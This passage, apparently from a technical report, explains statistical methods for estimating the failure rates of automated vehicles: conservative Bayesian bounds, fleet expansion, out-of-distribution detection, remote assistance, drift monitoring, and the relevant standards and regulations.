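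A track record of comparable systems would be the most direct evidence. To show with 95 per cent confidence that at least 90 per cent of systems developed in a certain way meet the target, an assessor would need 29 such systems that all meet it. Confirming a failure rate below 10⁻⁸ per mile would take about 300 million failure-free miles for each system, or 8.7 billion miles in total, and no such track record exists for automated cars.

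Assessors therefore have to rely partly on expert judgement. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, point to formal interview methods that make such judgements easier to check and less prone to bias. They recommend repeating the calculation with every value of *a* that the evidence could support, and don't claim that the interview methods uncover a single correct value.

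Experts can be badly wrong even about systems that have gone through expensive development and checking. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, recall that the early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the control software of the first Ariane 5 rocket was certain to destroy it.

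The method is conservative only relative to the assessor's prior beliefs. Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent confident that the hypothetical vehicle's failure rate is at most 10⁻⁸ per mile, but the true rate is 6 × 10⁻⁷. The vehicle has a 55 per cent chance of driving a million miles without a failure. If it does, the lower bound on the assessor's confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁷ rises to 91 per cent, even though the true rate is six times that high.

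### Fatalities on the road

Zhao and colleagues apply the method to Kalra and Paddock's shortest test, which requires 275 million miles without a death. The requirement falls to 69 million miles for an assessor who is 90 per cent sure that the cars are 100 times safer than people, and rises to 476 million for one who is 10 per cent sure.

A single death removes the advantage. After one death, the assessor with 90 per cent prior confidence needs 3.88 billion miles to support a rate of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per mile, while a standard Bayesian calculation that treats all rates as equally likely beforehand needs 1.15 billion.

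The least favourable prior changes after a failure. While the record is clean, this prior gives a good car the highest rate that the belief allows, so that the record counts as little as possible in the car's favour. A death counts most against the car if a good car would almost never kill anyone, so the prior then moves to the lowest rate allowed. The assessor therefore has to state a lowest possible rate as well, which Zhao and colleagues set at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile to allow for tyre and engine failures. If a good car's rate could be zero, one death would reduce the lower bound on confidence to zero, and no later driving would raise it again.

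### A new city or a new version

Zhao and colleagues also consider a car that has driven 69 million miles in city A without a death and then moves to city B. The assessor has some confidence that the car's fatality rate in B is no worse than in A. The same calculation applies if A and B are two versions of the software.

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further miles needed in B without a death |
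|---|---|
| 1 | none |
| 0.99 | 19 million |
| 0.8 | 170 million |

A doubt of 1 per cent adds 19 million miles to the required mileage. With a doubt of 20 per cent, B requires more than twice the mileage that A did, because the assessor has only an indirect reason to expect the car to be safe in B.

More miles in A reduce the mileage needed in B, but only up to a point. A very long clean record in A makes it more likely that A is unusually safe, and therefore that B is worse. This is reasonable if, for example, A is dry and B has snow.

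Test drivers in prototype cars take over when they think the car is about to make a mistake, and these takeovers have become less frequent over the years. Zhao and colleagues consider extrapolating this trend from earlier software versions useful for planning but not for a claim about safety. A new version can break the trend, and the extrapolation will not show this until the next failure. Takeovers may also become less frequent because drivers trust the car more and watch it less closely.

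### Failures that come in runs

The formula for the least confidence treats every mile as a separate draw. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, replace this with a model in which failures can cluster. Let x be the overall probability of failure on a mile and r the probability that a failure on one mile is followed by another on the next. The chance of n clean miles is

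(1 − x) · [1 − (1 − r)x/(1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹ ≈ e^(−n·x·(1 − r)), for small x.

If r equals x, failures are independent. If r is 0.9, they come in runs of ten on average, and a failure-free record provides only as much evidence as a tenth of its mileage would if failures were independent. The hypothetical vehicle would then have a 55 per cent chance of driving ten million miles without a failure, compared with 0.2 per cent if its failures were independent and its overall failure rate were the same.

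Salako and Zhao ask the assessor how likely it is that failures cluster, and then find the least favourable beliefs that fit the answer. In their nuclear example, ignoring doubt about clustering could make the result "extremely optimistic". In a simplified calculation of this effect for the car, the assessor starts with the same 90 per cent confidence, but assigns one of the remaining ten percentage points to the possibility that the car has a failure rate just above 10⁻⁷ and fails either on every mile or on none.

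| Failure-free miles | Confidence if failures are independent | Confidence with the added doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.957 | 0.950 |
| 100 million | 0.99999 | 0.971 |
| 1 billion | almost 1 | 0.004 |

The collapse in the last row follows from the assumptions, absurd as it looks. The calculation gives a good car a failure rate of exactly 10⁻⁸, so it would be very unlikely to drive a billion clean miles, while the car with one endless run of failures would nearly always produce such a record. Salako and Muhammad find the same pattern in a more detailed model, where confidence first rises with mileage and eventually falls towards zero. They attribute this to persistent easy conditions, which can produce long clean records even when the failure rate is too high.

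In practice, an assessor who had seen a billion miles without a failure would probably revise the belief that a good car has a failure rate of 10⁻⁸. The table still shows that more miles on the same easy roads can't remove doubt about whether those roads are typical.

### Expanding a fleet in stages

Companies usually start with a few cars and add more if nothing goes wrong. Bishop and colleagues calculate how fast a company can add them. They work out how far the fleet can drive before the chance of a mishap exceeds an agreed limit, without claiming that the long-run failure rate is low.

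In the simplest version, the assessor has a prior probability P₀ that the system has no dangerous faults at all. If the system does have faults, its failure rate x could be anything. After T miles without a mishap, the chance of another k·T miles without one is

[P₀ + (1 − P₀)(1 − x)^(T + kT)] ÷ [P₀ + (1 − P₀)(1 − x)^T].

The method uses whichever x makes this smallest. A very high x is unlikely after T miles without a mishap, and a very low x adds little risk over the next k·T miles, so the worst value lies in between. The table gives the prior probability needed for a 95 per cent chance of no mishap.

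| Future miles as a multiple of past miles | Prior probability of no faults |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.95 |

Moderate prior confidence is enough for a short extension, but for a period 100 times as long as the record, the company has to be almost 95 per cent sure already, and past driving adds very little.

Fleet growth shortens the period in calendar time. With a multiple of five and a constant fleet, one good year supports the next five. If the fleet grows by the same number of cars each month, its total mileage grows with the square of time, so the period h that follows t years satisfies

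(t + h)² = (k + 1) · t², or h = t · (√(k + 1) − 1).

For k = 5, one good year then supports about 1.45 more years. Five good years support 7.2 more, but only 5.8 if the company doubles its production at that point. A company can avoid a sharp drop by raising production in steps.

An automated car on public roads probably has some faults, so for the first test cars, Bishop and colleagues treat a very low accident rate as if it were zero. Suppose a company is 80 per cent confident that its cars cause no more than one accident per 100 million kilometres, and it accepts a 10 per cent chance of an accident in the next stage. It can then drive three times its past distance. If it drives one car in the first month, it can drive three in the second and nine in the third, for a total of 13 car-months. It can then drive another 39 car-months, which would take nine cars 4.3 months. At 10,000 kilometres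 per car per month, the approximation works for about the first 100 car-months.

The plan fails if the prior confidence is misplaced. The invented vehicle has a 94 per cent chance of completing 100,000 miles without a failure. If its developers started out 92 per cent confident that it had no faults, then after those miles they could drive 500,000 more with a supposed 95 per cent chance of no failure, when the real chance is 74 per cent.

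Bishop and colleagues state that the vehicle must not change and that future demands must have the same distribution as past ones. They warn against using summer driving to predict winter driving, and note that one test car can't sample every region where the later fleet will operate. This seriously limits the method because companies often expand by adding districts, night service or motorways. The calculation justifies running more cars on the same routes, but adding new routes requires separate evidence that they are no worse than the existing ones.

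In the simplest version, a single accident also reduces confidence to zero. That is reasonable in the first few hundred thousand miles, but a large fleet will eventually have an accident even if it is acceptably safe. After enough accidents, ordinary statistics can estimate the rate. Bishop and colleagues leave the period in between to future research.

### Failure logs without failure types

The way engineers record failures can also make cautious calculations wrong. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that checks the car's planned movements and either allows them or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by not intervening when there is. Some logs record which type of failure occurred, and others record only that the monitor failed.

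Logging failure types takes much more work than keeping a log without them. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, engineers can't tell from the outcome whether braking was necessary. They have to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, usually in a simulator.

If there are no failures, the missing detail makes no difference. In one example, an assessor who is 90 per cent confident that the monitor fails in at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its decisions, and who needs 95 per cent confidence in a looser limit, requires the same number of failure-free decisions with either kind of log.

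After one failure, the results depend heavily on whether the log records the type of failure. If it doesn't, a limited number of further clean decisions always restores the lost confidence. If it does, the least favourable belief is that a good monitor makes only the other type of error. Under that belief, a good monitor would almost never miss a danger, so a missed danger is strong evidence of a bad monitor. A false alarm would be equally strong evidence under the opposite belief.

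The size of the effect depends on which error probabilities the assessor can rule out. If the evidence shows that each type of error has a probability of at least 10⁻¹⁵, confidence can recover. But after about 9 × 10¹¹ clean decisions and one failure, recovery takes around 10¹³ more clean decisions, roughly 1,000 times as many as when failures aren't separated by type. If the evidence sets a lower limit only on the combined probability of the two types, confidence never recovers.

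An infinite requirement may seem too pessimistic, since few engineers would believe that a monitor can never give a false alarm. Salako and Muhammad describe their reliability targets as illustrative, so the factor of 1,000 doesn't apply to any real car. More generally, they argue that a worst-case calculation is cautious only for the data it uses. Knowing the type of failure would lower the assessor's justified confidence, whichever type it was.

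They also offer a remedy for incomplete logs. The assessor calculates the least confidence for every possible combination of failure types and reports the lowest. Two failures could be two false alarms, two missed dangers, or one of each.

Missing information about driving conditions can have a similar effect. Salako and Muhammad discuss a comparison by Peter Popov in which a conservative assessment that ignored the car's operating modes sometimes gave a more optimistic result than one that recorded them. A log that records two failures in ten million miles, but not that both occurred in smoke, could mislead an assessor in the same way.

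### Which results need a stable distribution

*A Formalism for Conservative Claims about Dependability* states that this kind of testing usually requires each test case to be as likely in the test as in operation. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) also draws its demands from an operational profile, although it allows outcomes to depend on one another. Most of the Bayesian results therefore assume a stable operating distribution.

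| Method | Change that it allows | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation bound | Any change up to d, including new conditions | The vehicle's failure probability on each input |
| Ratio bound | Any tested input up to c times as common | As above, with no untested inputs |
| Bishop and Povyakalo | New shares for listed classes, if known or limited | The mixture within each class |
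| Conservative Bayesian inference with one failure rate | None | The operating distribution and the software |
| Zhao and colleagues on two cities or versions | One change, from A to B | Conditions within A and within B |
| Salako and Zhao | Clustered failures | The overall failure probability |
| Bishop and colleagues | More vehicles | The operating distribution and the vehicle |
| Salako and Muhammad | Missing failure types | Software and surroundings |

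An assessor can combine a Bayesian bound on the failure rate with a bound on d, the mismatch between test and operating conditions. Suppose ten million failure-free miles give 95.7 per cent confidence that the rate on the test routes is below 10⁻⁷ per mile, and separate evidence gives 95 per cent confidence that d is at most 10⁻⁷. The chance that at least one of these claims is wrong is at most 4.3 + 5 = 9.3 per cent, so the assessor can be at least 90.7 per cent confident that the rate in operation is below 2 × 10⁻⁷ per mile. If instead 1 per cent of the miles in a new city could involve conditions that the test never included, the bound rises to about one failure per 100 miles, however many failure-free miles the test recorded.

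## Limiting and monitoring the conditions met after release

A bound on the failure rate is of little use if 1 per cent of a car's miles involve conditions that no test included. Operators can reduce that share by keeping their cars out of such conditions, and can reduce the danger in the untested miles that remain by making the cars stop or ask a person for help.

### Keeping cars within tested conditions

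An operator who excludes a set of conditions E from the ODD removes their terms from the weighted sum and rescales the rest:

λ = Σ p(i)·f(i) ÷ (1 − P(E)), summed over all inputs i outside E.

If the hypothetical vehicle never drove through smoke, its failure rate would fall from 6 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁷ per mile with no change to its software. But the operator has to learn about the smoke before the car reaches it. Suppose dispatchers close the streets near every reported fire, which keeps the cars out of 80 per cent of smoky miles. The other 20 per cent are near fires that nobody has reported yet. Smoke then contributes 10⁻⁷ failures per mile instead of 5 × 10⁻⁷, and the total rate is 2 × 10⁻⁷.

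Limits on where the car can drive are the easiest to enforce, because enforcing them only requires the car's position on a map. Limits on weather depend on forecasts and sensors, and fog can form during a trip. Betschinske and colleagues note that ISO 21448 does not let engineers confine their search for hazards to the ODD.

A speed limit mainly lowers the failure probabilities f(i). On a wet road, the car that needed 50 metres to stop from 20 metres per second needs only 15 metres to stop from 10 metres per second. The shorter distance also helps the car stop in time for obstacles that nobody has listed, as long as it detects them.

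Restrictions also keep earlier evidence relevant, since a car that stays on its tested routes meets much the same conditions as before. Companies lose some of this advantage when they expand. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo was deploying cars to 15 American cities by August 2026, and that the cars kept meeting situations they had no script for.

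### The failure rate in three parts

Let a be the share of miles in familiar conditions that the car accepts as familiar, u the share in unfamiliar conditions that it fails to detect, and d the share in which its detector raises an alarm, rightly or wrongly. The failure rate is

λ = a·f_a + u·f_u + d·f_d,

where each f is the failure probability per mile in that group. After an alarm the car switches to a fallback, such as slowing down, pulling over or requesting help, so f_d measures how often the fallback fails.

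Suppose engineers give the hypothetical vehicle a detector that catches 90 per cent of smoky miles. Undetected smoke then makes up one mile in ten million. If the missed smoke is no more dangerous than the rest, the vehicle fails in half of those miles, and smoke's contribution to the failure rate falls from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, excluding the risk of the fallback. If the detector misses only smoke in which the vehicle always fails, the contribution is 10⁻⁷ per mile.

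If one alarm in 1,000 leads to a failure, perhaps because another car hits the stopped vehicle, correct alarms for smoke add only about 10⁻⁹ failures per mile. False alarms in ordinary driving can add many more, because ordinary driving is about a million times as common as smoke.

| False alarms | Total failure rate per mile |
|---|---|
| No detector | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| None | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| One per 100,000 miles | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
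| One per 10,000 miles | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| One per 1,000 miles | 1.15 × 10⁻⁶ |

The detector makes the vehicle safer only if false alarms are rarer than about one per 2,200 miles. Even at one per 10,000 miles, fewer than one alarm in 100 is due to smoke. The fallback may also be more dangerous in smoke than in clear air, because other drivers can't see a stationary car. If the fallback fails in a tenth of smoky miles, smoke contributes 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ in total, nearly three times the contribution from undetected smoke alone.

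*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) argues that a good monitor should increase safety without making the system less available, and should intervene only when a perception error is hazardous. For example, a pedestrian in an unusual coat may look unlike the network's training data but still be easy to detect, in which case an alarm would only add risk.

### Tests of unfamiliar-input detection

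A neural network that sorts lidar points into known categories has to put an unknown object into one of them. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) shows a network labelling an armchair on the road as part of the road surface. A detector of unfamiliar inputs scores each point and flags any that score above a threshold.

Li and colleagues train their detector on artificial anomalies. They raise random patches of road in ordinary lidar scans into irregular bumps and label the bumps as unfamiliar. The detector also learns the network's usual pattern of outputs for each category, so that rare but familiar objects such as bicycles don't automatically get high anomaly scores.

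They tested it on a dataset from *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025). Nekrasov and colleagues recorded 70 drives past unexpected objects, such as chairs, buckets and surfboards. In 68 of them, helpers had placed the objects on quiet roads. The results below come from 51 drives whose labels the organisers keep secret. MaxLogit scores each point by the network's highest category output, and a deep ensemble combines several networks.

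| Detector | Ordinary points flagged when it catches 95% of anomalous points | Unexpected objects found |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 58.1% | 16.8% |
| MaxLogit | 81.5% | 26.1% |
| Li and colleagues | 3.3% | 25.6% |

The new detector flags far fewer ordinary points, but it still flags 3.3 per cent of them. That would be 3,300 points in a scan with 100,000 ordinary points, while a typical object in the dataset has fewer than 50. After grouping flagged points into objects, the detector found only about a quarter of the unexpected objects. MaxLogit found slightly more, but its scores imply that only about 1 per cent of the objects it reported were real anomalies, compared with about 40 per cent for the new detector.

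At a detection rate of 25.6 per cent, smoke would contribute 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ per mile to the invented vehicle's failure rate instead of 5 × 10⁻⁸. The comparison is rough, because the test counts objects in single scans and a car gets several scans as it approaches. The test also requires the detector to outline an object fairly closely, whereas a car might brake for a partial outline. On the other hand, the test leaves out objects beyond 50 metres or with very few lidar points. It contains no smoke, and Nekrasov and colleagues excluded unusual situations such as crashes or strange driving.

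### Why detection rates may not transfer

A detection rate is itself an average over conditions:

D = Σ r(k)·D(k), summed over all unfamiliar conditions k,

where r(k) is each condition's share of unfamiliar miles and D(k) is the probability of detecting it. Engineers know even less about these shares than about the operating distribution as a whole. If a detector catches 95 per cent of staged buckets and chairs but only 20 per cent of smoke and loose cables, and each group makes up half of the unfamiliar miles, its overall rate is 57.5 per cent.

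The lidar results show how unstable such rates are. Li and colleagues' detector found 50.5 per cent of unexpected objects on the 19 drives that researchers can use during development, about twice the share it found on the hidden drives, even though both sets came from the same project and used the same sensors.

The choice of training examples also matters. Driving datasets contain leftover objects, such as rubbish bins and parking meters, that belong to none of the network's categories. Li and colleagues tried using only these as examples of unfamiliar objects. When set to detect 95 per cent of unfamiliar points on the development drives, the detector also flagged 22.5 per cent of ordinary points, compared with 1.9 per cent when trained with only the artificial bumps. They attribute the poor result to the leftovers' limited variety.

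Even "95 per cent detection" depends on having examples of the anomalies. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, explains that researchers usually set the threshold from the anomalies' scores and then count how many normal inputs exceed it. An operator can't do this for conditions that nobody has recorded.

Some monitors can be built without examples of unfamiliar conditions. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) builds a statistical model of the training images' features and flags new images that fit it poorly. Flagged images had a higher risk of perception errors. This makes the method useful as a warning, but the result doesn't show what share of unknown failures it would catch.

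To demonstrate that share, an operator would need a random sample of unfamiliar encounters. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a detector catches at least 90 per cent of them takes 29 encounters without a miss. If unfamiliar conditions occur on one mile in a million, collecting that sample would take about 29 million miles of driving. Someone would also have to review the recordings, independently of the detector, to find any encounters it missed.

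### Requesting help from a person

A car that detects an unfamiliar situation can contact an employee in a remote office. Koopman considers robotaxis unviable for general use without such assistance, except within very narrow operating limits, and gives four requirements for making it safe:

- The car has to recognise that it needs help, although learned systems tend to be overconfident in unusual situations.
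- The assistant has to understand the situation, which may mean reviewing what happened earlier. A live view may not show whether a person on the ground tripped or was struck.
- The assistant needs enough time and enough control over the car to resolve the problem. Understanding it can take tens of seconds.
- The company has to keep the assistants' own mistakes rare, because the car often can't correct them. A car that asks whether a light is red has no better way to check the answer.

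All four steps have to succeed. If the car requests help in 90 per cent of smoky miles and the remaining steps succeed with probabilities of 95, 95 and 99 per cent, help works in 80 per cent of smoky miles. If a failure at any step is as dangerous as an undetected condition, smoke contributes about 10⁻⁷ per mile, twice the figure based on detection alone.

Autonomous vehicle companies describe remote assistance as advice. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) explains that remote specialists at the truck company Aurora can't steer, brake or accelerate. If nobody answers a request, the truck should carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Tesla, however, lets its operators drive a car remotely as a last resort, at up to 10 miles per hour, according to its letter in the same collection.

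Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a typical one-way signal delay of 150 milliseconds to American offices and 250 milliseconds to offices abroad. The agent's response takes longer, usually seconds. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey, cars may request advice even when they could proceed confidently, and they resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. Waymo does not rely on its agents to prevent an imminent collision.

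The companies also say that their cars can reject unsafe advice. However, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, describes an American accident investigation into a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. One case doesn't give an error rate, but it shows that the car's own checks don't catch every mistake.

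All seven companies that Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene. Without that frequency, outsiders can't estimate how much the fallback contributes to the failure rate. Staffing figures give only a rough upper limit on the number of requests. Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time and its cars drive 4 million miles a week, which works out to one agent-hour for every 340 miles. If each request took 30 seconds of an agent's time, the agents could handle one request every three miles, but the actual number could be far lower.

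A fallback that works for one car can fail when hundreds need it at once, as happened in the San Francisco blackout. Koopman told Yoshida that the city should hold a full rehearsal for robotaxis, like the emergency exercises that American airports must run every three years. A rehearsal could reveal missing staff or wrong phone numbers before an earthquake happens, but it would test only one disaster scenario at a time.

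### Early signs of a rising failure rate

After release, engineers can monitor leading indicators that are much more frequent than crashes, such as requests for help, hard braking and illegal manoeuvres that harm nobody. Koopman argues that companies should treat a potentially severe event as a safety problem even when luck prevents harm, and should fix a fault the first time they see it.

An indicator is most useful when it checks a specific assumption in the failure-rate calculation. Suppose engineers assumed that smoke occurs on one mile in a million, but a fleet meets it on 20 of its first ten million miles. If the assumption were right and smoky miles were independent, the chance of 20 or more would be about 0.3 per cent. The engineers can therefore correct their exposure estimate without waiting for enough crashes to reveal the error. The evidence is much weaker, however, if all 20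 miles came from one fire. If the count came from the car's own detector, the true number is probably higher.

Kodiak, another self-driving truck company, has built such updating into its risk model. According to Smith's *Quantifying Safety Knowns and Unknowns*, the model estimates the risk of each scenario separately and updates the result as data arrive. Missing evidence raises the estimated risk. A separate search tool adds errors to simulated signals and passes the resulting faults to the model. Kodiak used it to find that the truck could misjudge the speed of stalled vehicles, a fault that the company estimates would take tens of thousands of road miles to appear once. Smith publishes no collision rates, so outsiders cannot check the model's accuracy.

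### Testing for a changed mix of conditions

The simplest test for drift compares counts. Suppose 90 per cent of the test miles were clear, 8 per cent rainy and 2 per cent foggy, and a later sample of 10,000 independent miles contains 8,900 clear, 850 rainy and 250 foggy ones. The chi-squared statistic adds up the squared differences between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count:

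100²/9,000 + 50²/800 + 50²/200 ≈ 16.7.

With three conditions, values above 6 occur by chance less than 5 per cent of the time, so the mix has almost certainly changed. But with the failure rates assumed earlier, the average rises only from 1.34 to about 1.40 failures per million miles.

The same test would usually miss a far more serious change. If smoke became ten times as common, the invented vehicle's failure rate would rise more than eightfold, yet a 10,000-mile sample would have only about a 10 per cent chance of including a smoky mile. Engineers should therefore make the sample large enough to detect the changes that matter for the failure rate. For rare conditions, that may again require millions of miles.

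A car also needs to notice sudden changes during a trip. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) treats this as a change-point problem. The car's errors in predicting traffic follow a distribution f until an unknown moment and a different distribution g afterwards. A standard method, called CUSUM, adds up the evidence for g:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + ln[g(e)/f(e)]),

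where e is the latest error. The car raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h.

A higher threshold h gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay. The average time to a false alarm is at least eʰ steps, while the delay grows roughly in proportion to h. At ten steps a second, h ≈ 10.5 guarantees an average of at least an hour between false alarms, and h ≈ 17.4 guarantees 1,000 hours. The higher of these thresholds makes the delay about 1.7 times as long. If the errors add two units of evidence per step after the change, the delay rises from about 0.5 to 0.9 seconds, and a car at 20 metres per second travels about 7 metres further before the alarm.

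The formula requires the distribution of errors in the new condition, which engineers don't know when the condition is unfamiliar. The paper's alternative requires only the smallest error shift that the car should detect. Like the car's record of near misses, it still leaves out pedestrians that the car never detects.

### Evidence after a software update

A software update affects only part of this evidence. It doesn't change how often smoke occurs on a road, so records from weather stations remain valid. The failure probability in smoke, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate may change, so engineers have to measure them again. They can replay recordings of unfamiliar situations to check that the new version still detects them, but this can't reveal new faults in situations nobody recorded.

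Indicators also need a new baseline when the software changes. Waymo reports that software improvements have greatly reduced requests for help per mile. The cars may be handling more situations by themselves, but requests would also fall if the software had become overconfident. To distinguish the two, engineers could review a random sample of drives in which the car made no request. Waymo says it tests in every release cycle that the car rejects unsafe path suggestions, but this test covers only how the car responds to advice, not whether it requests help when it should.

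### Standards and laws

ISO 21448, published in 2022, requires the manufacturer to show that the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets an acceptance criterion. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the standard recommends methods such as exploring scenarios on real roads and running long-term fleet tests. After release, the manufacturer must monitor the system in the field, which can include checking whether the original risk estimate was accurate. The standard allows several ways to choose an acceptable risk and gives its calculation for emergency braking only as an example.

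UL 4600, an American standard, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument supported by evidence. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (Cieslik, Expósito Jiménez and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard's section on safety performance indicators, under which the manufacturer should present a strategy for collecting and evaluating the indicators and making improvements. UL 4600 does not prescribe a formula for calculating a failure rate from them.

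UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, includes a model of a competent and careful human driver that helps separate preventable collisions from unavoidable ones. Cieslik and colleagues explain that the model is built around foreseeable accidents, so it is of little help with unknown scenarios. The UN's wider assessment guidelines combine testing and audits with feedback from cars in service. A broader UN regulation on automated driving was due for a vote in June 2026, and its drafts relied on a safety case, audits and in-service reporting.

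The European Union comes closest to setting a numerical safety limit. Regulation 2022/1426, as adopted in 2022, includes an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, but lets manufacturers use other measures and methods. At an average of 30 miles per hour, the limit equals one death per 300 million miles, about a third of the American rate in 2013. Demonstrating that rate with driving data alone would take about 900 million miles without a death. The regulation also requires manufacturers to report safety-relevant events in service.

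Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles under which automated vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and it requires the government to monitor how authorised vehicles perform. It contains no method for estimating the risk from unknown conditions. As of 2025, the government planned to implement the Act in full in the second half of 2027.

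In the United States, operators must report certain crashes to the federal road safety agency, but manufacturers certify their own vehicles and don't need to submit a failure-rate estimate for approval. Markey's report found no federal standards for remote assistance. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, July 2026) describes proposed federal standards meant to stop robotaxis from blocking emergency crews.
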